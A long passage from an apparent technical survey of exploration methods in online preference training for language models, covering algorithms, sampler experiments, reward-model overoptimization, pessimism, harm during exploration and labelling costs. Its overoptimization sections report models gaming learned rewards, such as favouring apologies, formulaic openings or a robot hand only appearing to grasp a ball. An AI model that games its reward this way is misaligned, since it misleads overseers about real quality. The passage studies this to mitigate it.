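With only the reference model as the opponent, the policy would have to come within 0.03 percentage points of the best win rate to guarantee a reward of 7.4. The average preference regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so the bound would require about 100,000 times as many labels as for one of these intervals.

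With about R intervals, SE-POPO comes within ε of the best reward using a number of labels proportional to

d × R^7 × log(N/δ) / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The number of labels in XPO's guarantee grows with exp(4R). If R is 8, R^7 is about 2 million and exp(4R) is about 79 trillion. The other factors in the two bounds differ, so this comparison shows only how they depend on R. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that beta shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so it says little about training with a strong KL penalty.

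A more recent result also suggests that the exponential factor is avoidable. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed (2026) proves a regret bound for general reward functions that avoids the usual unfavourable dependence on the slope, and concludes that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. His bound uses a new version of the eluder dimension, which may be as hard to estimate for a language model as the original.

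### SE-POPO in practice

Computing SE-POPO's bonus exactly requires sampling new responses from the policy at every gradient step, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. Their practical version keeps only the average of sigma(−implicit reward) over the sampler's responses. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most beta/2 times a KL divergence from the reference model.

Like XPO's term, SE-POPO's simplified bonus makes the sampler's responses less likely. While the implicit rewards of those responses are close to zero, the two gradients are almost proportional. They differ more when a response has become much less likely, because the logistic function flattens and SE-POPO's gradient shrinks.

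Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. The table shows the final results.

| Test | Judge | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training prompts, win rate | Training reward model | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| AlpacaEval prompts, win rate | Training reward model | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Separate model | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
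| MT-Bench, out of 10 | Separate model | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first on every test, but its lead was small when the training reward model was the judge: about 1 percentage point over DPO and at most 0.6 over XPO. Chen and colleagues consider this the more important test. They argue that the same kind of rater usually supplies the labels and judges the deployed model, so public benchmarks are a poor guide to practical performance. SE-POPO's 4-point lead over DPO appears only on one of those benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0.

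The three AlpacaEval 2.0 scores also match those for DPO, XPO and POPO in the later DEPO paper by Zhang, Tang and colleagues. The two papers probably report the same runs, so the DEPO paper does not independently confirm XPO's lead over DPO. SE-POPO did best on four of nine academic tests, DPO on three and XPO on two. These experiments also used ordinary requests, so they do not test whether SE-POPO helps when reward gaps are very large.

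### Pairing consecutive policies

Li and Yan propose replacing the opponent in every round. Their algorithm looks for rewards that fit the labels and make some policy much better than the current one. The optimal policy for those rewards becomes the new policy, and the rater compares one of its responses with one from the old policy. The label therefore tests the improvement that the optimistic estimate predicted. In the second example above, once both policies mostly give B and C, the rater compares those two directly.

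For a problem with a fixed set of responses and no prompt, they prove that regret grows roughly as

T^((beta + 1)/(beta + 2)).

The remaining factors are polynomial in R and the number of responses. When beta is close to zero, the exponent of T is close to the usual 1/2. Over a million rounds, the power of T in the bound is about 1,000 for a beta near zero, 1,400 for a beta of 0.1 and 10,000 for a beta of 1. Li and Yan conjecture that removing exponential factors inevitably makes regret grow faster with T.

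Li and Yan's regret bound grows slowly as the reference model gets worse. If the reference model gives good responses up to κ times less often than bad ones, the bound grows with κ^beta, which is only about 2 when κ is 1,000 and beta is 0.1. They also prove that regret can grow in proportion to κ when the algorithm compares against responses from the reference model. But their bound is polynomial in the number of responses, which makes it useless for a language model unless the analysis can group similar responses, and they do not test the algorithm on a language model.

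Wu, Shi and colleagues' 2026 analysis of other penalties also pairs the current policy with the previous one. Their algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, and its regret grows only with log T. The proof bounds each round's regret by the squared uncertainty about a pair of responses, one from each policy. The rater labels pairs of this kind, so labelling directly reduces the uncertainty in this bound.

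The regret bound also contains a constant that depends on the penalty. It is 1 for the usual KL penalty, lower for a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence, and at least 1 for forward KL. Since the analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, it does not show that comparing consecutive policies solves the problem of large reward gaps. The simulations compare whole algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of the opponent.

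### Sampling uneven pairs on purpose

Some samplers deliberately favour pairs with large reward gaps, which seems to contradict the argument for evenly matched opponents. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how quickly gradient descent on the DPO loss corrects the implicit rewards if it has the exact gradient. Near the right answer, the correction for each pair is proportional to the slope of the logistic function, so large gaps converge slowly. Shi and colleagues compensate by sampling each pair in proportion to

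1/slope = 2 + exp(gap) + exp(−gap).

One approach mixes two kinds of response pairs. In the first, both responses are drawn uniformly at random. In the second, one response comes from a distribution tilted towards high rewards and the other from one tilted towards low rewards.

With uniform sampling, the largest error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. A practical version of the mixed sampler, which uses implicit rewards because the true ones are unknown, reduces this bound to 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 with uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 with the mixed sampler.

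The two arguments differ because Shi and colleagues' main theorems leave out label noise. If the rater reports exact preference probabilities, a pair with a gap of 8 gives a small but reliable correction, and sampling it more often solves the problem. If the rater only picks a winner, hundreds of labels on that pair provide only as much information as one label on an even pair. The theorems also assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the sampler chooses the most uneven pair only 27% more often than an even one.

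For language models, Shi and colleagues draw some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution further from the reference model than the policy is, in the same direction, and the other comes from a distribution between the policy and the reference model. They generate these responses by combining the two models' scores for each token.

Wu, Shi and colleagues extend the mixed sampler to other penalties, and it did best in their simulations. With the usual KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, 50% to 56% of its pairs contain one response tilted towards high estimated rewards and one tilted towards low ones.

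### Experiments that vary the opponent

Shi and colleagues trained models with four samplers for three rounds. A reward model provided preference probabilities during training and judged the final responses. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF: win rate | Safe-RLHF: average reward | Iterative-Prompt: win rate | Iterative-Prompt: average reward |
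|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | −1.37 | 79.0% | 2.10 |
| Current policy and reference model | 78.7% | −1.04 | 82.1% | 2.49 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | −0.99 | 83.5% | 3.13 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | −0.90 | 84.4% | 3.32 |

Using the current policy for at least one response clearly helped. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the mixed sampler beat ordinary DPO by 7.4 and 5.4 points. Its lead over drawing both responses from the current policy was only 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

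Win rates were similar whether the second response came from the current policy or the reference model. On Iterative-Prompt, however, average reward was 0.64 higher when both responses came from the current policy. A win rate against the reference model can fail to show such a difference because it barely rises once the trained model wins most comparisons.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with iterative DPO. After two rounds, the win rate against the starting model was 87.0% when both responses in each pair came from the current policy and 86.8% when one came from the starting model. After three rounds, the rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. The rewards of the model's responses hardly changed between the second and third rounds when the starting model supplied one response in each pair, but changed much more when the current policy supplied both.

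These results suggest that the current policy is a better opponent than the reference model, at least on ordinary requests. The disadvantage of using the weaker opponent is probably modest at these win rates. If the new response had an 89% chance of winning on every prompt, a label would still carry about 39% as much information as one on an evenly matched pair. But an average of 89% could also include prompts where the new response always wins, and labels on those prompts would carry very little information.

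Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical explanation for the success of two current responses. If a batch is large enough, training on it brings the policy closer to the optimal one, so the next batch covers good responses better and is more informative. For policies that depend linearly on known features, they prove that the error then shrinks by a constant factor in each round. The total number of labels is proportional to

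C × log(1/ε),

where C measures the worst coverage that training may encounter and ε is the target error. A method that only ever samples from the starting model can need C/ε² labels. With an ε of 0.1, the two multiples of C are 2.3 and 100.

The logarithm can't account for all the labels needed at very high accuracy. Even a comparison between evenly matched responses gives limited information, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy labels with any sampler. The likely benefit is that poor coverage no longer multiplies this number.

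The theorem also assumes that the optimal policy still varies its responses. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example with a beta of 0.01, the optimal policy gives the common response less than once in 10^16 attempts, so the guarantee is almost useless there. Kim and colleagues also propose choosing comparisons by a design computed before training, which removes the dependence on coverage and guarantees convergence in two rounds.

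### When preferences do not follow a single reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of comparison response affects how many labels training needs, but for objectives such as DPO it need not change the policy that training would reach with unlimited labels. If raters' choices do not follow from a single reward, it can change that policy too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that favours responses with a high win rate against the sampler.

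Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first and third figures would imply that A beats C 97% of the time, so no single reward fits all three. If the opponent is drawn uniformly from A, B and C, A wins 57% of comparisons and B wins 62%, so IPO favours B even though raters prefer A to each alternative. If the sampler instead draws A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, A wins 52% and B wins 47%, so IPO favours A.

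Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed sampler puts such a winner first for every set of preferences, but that some sampler does for any given set with a winner. The samplers in their proof put more weight on responses that raters prefer, which supports using an improved policy as the opponent.

Repeatedly using the latest policy can destabilise training if updates are too aggressive and most responses come from that policy. Training can oscillate when preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When preferences follow a consistent ranking and are stronger between responses ranked further apart, as under the Bradley-Terry model, training can instead concentrate almost all probability on a few responses. Chen, He and colleagues find similar behaviour with DPO, and identify limits that keep training stable, both on the size of updates and on the share of responses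 from the current policy.

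## Reward errors and unsafe outputs outside the training data

Exploration leads the policy to responses that raters have not judged, where the reward estimate is least reliable. A high estimate there may mean that the response is better than any seen so far, or that the estimate is wrong. Optimism makes both kinds of response more likely, because only a label can distinguish them.

Picking the response with the highest estimated reward also favours responses whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose a reward model scores 100 untested responses that all have a true reward of 0, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 on average, so one of these responses will usually be picked over a better, familiar response with a known reward of 1. With 10,000 untested responses, the highest score will average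 about 3.9.

Random errors do less damage when they are equally large for every response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, if rewards and errors are also normally distributed, true reward still rises with estimated reward, but more slowly. If rewards and errors vary by the same amount, half of any apparent gain is real. Quality falls when errors are larger or more systematic away from the training data. For example, longer answers might be better among the responses raters compared, but a reward model that learns to favour length will keep favouring it after extra words stop helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly.

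More labels on the starting model's responses may not remove such errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. When it can't, the reward model that best fits the starting model's responses differs from the one that best fits a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data.

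### How new labels correct an error

If the rater is accurate and labels arrive in time, exploration exposes its own mistakes:

1. The reward estimate ranks an untested response above the familiar ones.
2. Training makes that response more likely, and eventually the policy writes it.
3. A rater compares it with a familiar response and, if the estimate was wrong, usually prefers the familiar one.
4. The new label lowers the estimate for this response and for similar ones, and the next policy writes them less often.

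Suppose the learner assigns a 90% probability to a new response being 2 points of reward better than a familiar one, and a 10% probability to it being 2 points worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 90% falls to 55% after the new response loses one comparison with the familiar one, and to 14% after it loses a second. Zhang and colleagues rely on this correction in SELM because the optimistic reward can be arbitrarily large in unexplored regions.

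Raters may be much less accurate on unfamiliar answers. If a rater picks the better response only 60% of the time, and the learner knows this, reaching the same 14% takes about 50 labels on average instead of about three. At 50% accuracy, the labels carry no information. Accuracy can fall below 50% when an answer looks more convincing than it is, and the labels then make the error worse. Gao and colleagues cite the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Expertise doesn't always solve this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about language models' responses, even with a shared rubric.

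A fixed AI ranker, like the small one that labels SELM's data, makes the same mistakes every time. If it favours apologies, each new label on an apologetic response reinforces the error. The learned rewards match the ranker more closely over time, and an ensemble trained on the ranker's labels becomes more certain. Disagreement within the ensemble therefore can't be used to detect the error, and finding it requires a different judge.

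### Overoptimization of a fixed reward model

Reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when the learned reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model's scores determined the labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

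The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted for each method and reward model. With reinforcement learning, the gain is largest at d = exp(a/b − 1). It has disappeared entirely by the time d is 2.7 times as large, or the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

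Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, while training four times on the same labels didn't. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't improve its gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) states that KL penalties significantly reduce reward hacking but also restrict what the policy can learn.

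DPO has the same problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With the weaker penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The problem was milder in the largest models, and IPO was more stable than the other two losses.

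The cause may be different with DPO. Its loss can be just as low for a policy that puts most of its probability on answers no rater has seen, as in the earlier case with four responses. In a small simulation, training with any of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward also had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's responses, so checking predictions on held-out labels would not have revealed the problem.

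### Whether fresh labels prevent it

Neither of these studies collected new labels during training, but Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what would happen if someone did. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Over k equal rounds, the gain from reinforcement learning would then be

d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

The best distance and the largest gain would both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, k. Gao and colleagues expected this relationship to stop holding once k is large enough.

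Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. They ran nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

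Fresh labels helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score at high divergence. The best version trained the proxy on the labels from every round, so by the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first. But versions that kept the amount of data constant improved almost as much, so the extra data wasn't the only cause.

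The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Continuing from the latest policy most closely matches Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add up, but with this approach the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's loss of randomness. A policy that has concentrated on bad responses produces few good ones for the rater to choose, so a better reward model may not be enough to correct it. Restarting from the original model was more reliable but lost the progress of earlier rounds.

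This is the most direct evidence that fresh labels reduce overoptimization, but the models were small and the same gold model both provided the labels and scored the results. In Asghari and colleagues' much larger experiments, earlier online algorithms still collapsed even with new labels throughout training.

Baldo and colleagues studied a more realistic case, using a 35-billion-parameter model. The reward model for counselling was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements, and the one for short stories on readers' preferences. Both stayed fixed during training. The researchers compared ordinary training with Dynalize, a method in which a language model reads a sample of responses every five steps and describes any suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to favour. A second model then checks every response and subtracts 0.5 from its reward for each of these patterns it contains.

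| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the counselling replies, but another judge also found that quality rose and then fell without the penalties.

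The researchers also tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected response contained a known exploit. They then trained a new policy from the start. Quality again rose and then fell, mostly because of new exploits. The repair had barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test data, from 78.5% to 78.6%, which shows that such accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to optimisation. However, an AI judge and the old reward model had chosen the preferred responses, so the repaired model could have inherited their errors. A single repair of this kind is therefore not enough, but new labels from psychologists might still work.

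Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 74% after three stages of this method, compared with 63% after ordinary PPO. But they flattened the weights so strongly that a pair 10^40 times as likely under the new policy would count at most about 10% more. They also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from loosening the penalty in steps. They did not compare the method with collecting new labels.

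Methods that update the reward model without outside labels face the same limit. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports that updating the policy and reward models together improves both, but warns that continuing the rounds indefinitely could lead to over-optimization.

### How far a given number of labels allows the policy to move

Optimisation can outrun labelling even when every label is accurate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement M comparisons can support. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K, the expected gain is at most

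s × sqrt( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The first limit applies because a policy close to its starting point cannot be very selective. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model the labels give no information about any others. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the policy further risks overoptimization and cannot raise the guaranteed gain.

More labels raise this limit very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger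 proxies.

The limit doesn't directly give a safe KL divergence for online training. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. The theory also assumes that the pairs were chosen without information about rewards. Active elicitation deliberately uses such information to choose pairs, so it might do better, but Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

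Without a reliable formula, developers have to watch for signs that the policy has moved too far. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of reward scores, disagreement between evaluators, and responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. It also advises testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

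### Pessimism

Pessimism uses the same uncertainty as optimism, with the opposite sign. If a response has an estimated reward r and uncertainty u, the two rules score it as

- optimistic: r + c × u
- pessimistic: r − c × u,

where c controls how much the uncertainty counts. In the earlier example, common response A had a reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and rare response B had a reward of 0.6, give or take 0.8. Optimism prefers B, by 1.4 to 1.1. Pessimism prefers A, by 0.9 to −0.2.

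*RewardUQ* lists several ways to apply pessimism. Training can subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards, discard uncertain samples, or maximise the lowest reward in an ensemble of reward models. Suppose three reward models give a familiar answer 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and an unfamiliar one 3.0, 2.5 and −0.5. The unfamiliar answer has the higher average, at 1.7, but maximising the lowest reward favours the familiar one.

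Using the lowest reward given by any model in the ensemble worked fairly well in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where the ensemble consisted of the reward models from successive rounds. With 160-million-parameter reward models, by the fourth round it came close to the best method, which trained one reward model on all the labels. It did worse with 70-million-parameter models. An ensemble also can't protect against an error that all its members share.

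The size of the uncertainty estimate matters more for pessimism than for choosing pairs to label, which often depends only on how the pairs rank by uncertainty. The unfamiliar answer's three scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9, and subtracting this puts it well below the familiar answer. If the estimate were ten times too small, the unfamiliar answer would still score about 1.5, higher than the familiar one.

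*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the pessimistic, offline counterpart to SELM. Like the offline version of VPO, the method reverses the sign of the optimism term, so that the term pulls the policy towards a baseline distribution. If the baseline is the chosen responses in the dataset, this term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating them.

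In the case with four responses, the supervised loss differs between policies that have the same DPO loss. It is 0.61 for the policy that stays with familiar answers and 1.19 for the policies that move to the excellent answer or to gibberish. It is lowest, at 0.50, when the policy matches the raters' choices, giving the usual answer 80% of the time, the curt one 20% and the others never. Pessimism removes the excellent answer along with the gibberish.

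Pessimism is reasonable when the data are fixed, because no later label will show which unfamiliar answers are good. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic policy succeeds, provided the data cover good responses well enough. During data collection, however, a policy that avoids a response because its reward is uncertain will never collect the labels that could reduce that uncertainty.

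### Exploring with one policy and deploying another

A developer can use optimism to choose what to try and pessimism to choose what to deploy, if different policies collect the data and serve users. Suppose the developer tries B 50 times before choosing between A and B for a million users. If B's reward is at the bottom of its range, the trials lose 50 × 1.2, or 60 points of reward. If it is at the top, deploying B instead of A gains 400,000 points. Deploying B without a trial could lose 1.2 million points.

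Mehta and colleagues' method collects labels optimistically, then outputs a cautious policy. A developer could similarly collect labels with SELM or XPO, then train a fresh model pessimistically on all the collected data.

This removes the conflict over which sign to use, but bad labels remain a problem. If a fixed ranker ranks apologies too highly, the exploratory policy will find apologetic responses, the ranker will rank them highly, and the cautious policy will treat them as well tested. A judge that did not supply the training labels therefore needs to check the final model.

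In practice, the exploratory and deployed policies are often not fully separate. SELM starts each round from the policy that explored in the last one, so any bad behavior that policy learned can carry over. Restarting from the original model prevents this and was the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. When users of a live product supply the labels, the exploratory policy is also the deployed one.

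### Harmful text during exploration

A response can be useful to label but too harmful to show anyone. Safety training makes harmful responses rare, and the terms in SELM and XPO favour responses that are rare under the reference model. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. A policy that refuses only 90% of the time has a KL(pi_ref, pi) of about 0.1, which these terms score as an improvement. Labels can counteract this if raters penalise harmful answers, but raters who judge only helpfulness may reward them. The optimism weights in published experiments are tiny, so the effect may be small, but nothing in the terms prevents it.

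The consequences of a bad response depend on who reads it. Gibberish wastes a paid rater's label, and repeatedly reading violent or abusive text may harm the rater. A user may act on dangerous medical advice before anyone labels it. Simulated users avoid this risk. Baldo and colleagues used a language model to play the patient when they trained on whole conversations, though it may not react as a real patient would.

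One way to limit harm is to measure it separately from quality. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. The average can stay below the limit even if a few responses are severely harmful, and the harm model, like a reward model, can make errors on unfamiliar text.

A stricter exploration rule would use optimistic estimates of quality and pessimistic estimates of harm. The policy could try a response of uncertain quality only if the highest plausible estimate of its harm were below a limit. With a limit of 5%, a promising response whose estimated chance of harm was between 0% and 20% would be excluded until labels on similar, permitted responses brought the top of that range below 5%. The policy may therefore never try a good response that is unlike all the permitted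 ones.

Showing that an exploratory policy is safe also takes a lot of data. If 300 independent responses contain no harmful ones, we can be 95% confident that the policy's rate of harm on similar prompts is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless responses. Each update changes the policy, so the evidence goes out of date. An automatic filter can screen far more responses than people can, but exploration will also produce responses that the filter misjudges. Dynalize has a similar weakness, since it can penalise a pattern only after the policy has started to produce it.

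The experiments described earlier don't establish whether exploratory methods are safe. The results for SELM, XPO, COPO, GEB, SE-POPO and DEPO mainly concern chat quality, academic tests, mathematics and programming. Li and colleagues also checked that GEB's responses were coherent, but harmful responses can also be coherent. None of these results measures how often a bonus leads the policy to write dangerous instructions, weakens its refusals or exposes raters to abusive text. To measure these effects, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the bonus, then compare harmful responses during data collection and in the final policy.

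## The cost in labels, computation and rater effort

Most exploration methods save labels by using more computation. They generate responses that raters never see, estimate how uncertain the reward is, and often update the model more frequently. Sending raters harder comparisons can also make each label slower to collect or less reliable. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends mainly on what a label costs.

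### Computation spent on each label

The table compares the responses that four methods generate for every label they collect.

| Method | Responses per label | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Passive online DPO | 2 | None |
| XPO | 2 | One more term in the loss |
| Google DeepMind's information-directed algorithm | 32 | 100 small networks score 120 pairs |
| ActiveDPO | 60 | One gradient per response |

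XPO generated a quarter as many responses as a baseline that trained on the best and worst of eight, but plain iterative DPO generated just as few.

The DeepMind algorithm generates 32 responses, of which 16 are candidates for labelling and 16 answer a second prompt used only to train the policy. The plain online version also generates 32, so estimating uncertainty adds only the ensemble, which accounts for well under 5% of the parameters.

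The total number of responses generated is also lower than it looks, because the algorithm needs fewer labels. At 20,000 labels it has generated 640,000 responses. The offline algorithm that Asghari and colleagues used as a baseline generates two responses for each label and two more to train the policy. At 200,000 labels it has a similar win rate and has generated 800,000 responses. So in this case saving labels probably did not require more generation overall.

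ActiveDPO uses more computation to choose pairs. In each round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 responses and computed a gradient for each one to select 50 pairs. Even with LoRA adapters, each gradient has 1% to 2% as many entries as the model has weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, storing 3,000 gradients at two bytes per number would take at least 420 gigabytes. Compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers reduces this to about 50 megabytes, but ActiveDPO still has to compute the full gradients first, and Lin and colleagues say this step takes most of the time.

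Retraining can take more computation than selection. Asghari and colleagues' periodic baseline restarts from the original model after every 25,600 labels and trains on all the labels collected so far. Over 200,000 labels, it processes about 917,000 training examples, 4.6 times as many as a single pass. Restarting after every 64 labels would raise this to about 313 million, so frequent updates are practical only if each one continues from the previous model.

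### Prices for human and AI labels

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference label costs $1.30. This figure is the $60,000 or more that an earlier data-collection project paid crowdworkers, divided by the number of samples it collected. The paper's own AI-labelled examples cost $0.0102 each for ordinary requests and $0.0194 for summaries, including generating the conversation and getting 32 votes on each pair from a 32-billion-parameter judge.

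Other prices vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preferences for training reward models, puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Experts cost more:

- Physicians received $4 for each comparison in *ProMedical* (2026). A comparison took about half an hour, because they also checked detailed criteria.
- For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made about 3,070 evaluations of legal work, half of them comparisons. Their time was worth about $48,500, or $16 per evaluation.

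AI labels are not always cheap either. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling one example costs at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. The task was sentiment analysis, but a preference judge that reasons at similar length would cost about as much.

### The break-even point

Suppose random selection needs N labels at a price of c each. Active selection reduces the number of labels by a fraction s but adds computation costing g per label. It is cheaper overall if

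(1 − s) × (c + g) < c, or equivalently s > g / (c + g).

*Random Is Hard to Beat* measures the extra computation used by Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which favours prompts with uncertain responses and pairs with large reward gaps. On an H200 GPU, one cycle of selecting data and updating the model took 181 seconds with this rule and 9 seconds with random selection. If the GPU rents for $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about $0.19.

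It is unclear how many labels each cycle produces. Times are reported in seconds per query, which suggests one label, but the training settings suggest a batch of 64 labeled pairs. For each case, the table shows the smallest saving in labels that would offset the extra computation.

| Source of the label | Price | Saving needed, 1 label per cycle | Saving needed, 64 labels per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
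| Open AI judge, ordinary requests | $0.0102 | 95% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.36 | 35% | 0.8% |
| Crowdworker | $1.30 | 13% | 0.2% |
| Physician | $4 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Lawyer | $16 | 1% | 0.02% |

With human labels, saving a third of the labels easily pays for the computation, even under the less favourable assumption. With the open AI judge, the same saving pays for it only if a cycle produces many labels, and selection would be harder to justify if the judge voted once instead of 32 times. Lin and colleagues defend ActiveDPO's computation by arguing that human labels usually cost far more. These prices support that argument, although their own experiments used labels from a reward model.

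Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving in labels. With human raters at $1.30 per label, that would cut the cost from $260,000 for 200,000 labels to $26,000 for 20,000. With the open AI judge, it would cut the cost from $2,040 to $204, and an engineer's time to build and tune the ensemble could easily cost more than the $1,836 saved.

When model-generated labels are cheap enough, a developer can label everything instead of choosing which items to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives an example from hate-speech detection, in which GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in a pool for $28, while human labels for 530 actively chosen comments cost $44.

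The choice of labeller can also matter more than the choice of pairs to label. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or AI-labelled data. Models trained on AI-labelled data achieved high win rates for $200 to $400. On ordinary requests, human-labelled data produced higher win rates for two of the three models, but only when the budget reached $13,000. On summaries, human-labelled data never matched AI-labelled data. Even if active selection cut the number of human labels needed tenfold, they would still cost about $1,300. However, an AI judge measured the win rates, and it may share some preferences with the AI judge that supplied the labels.

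### Waiting for raters

Reducing the number of labels saves a lot of time as well as money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. At 2,500 a week, 20,000 labels would take eight weeks and 200,000 would take about a year and a half.

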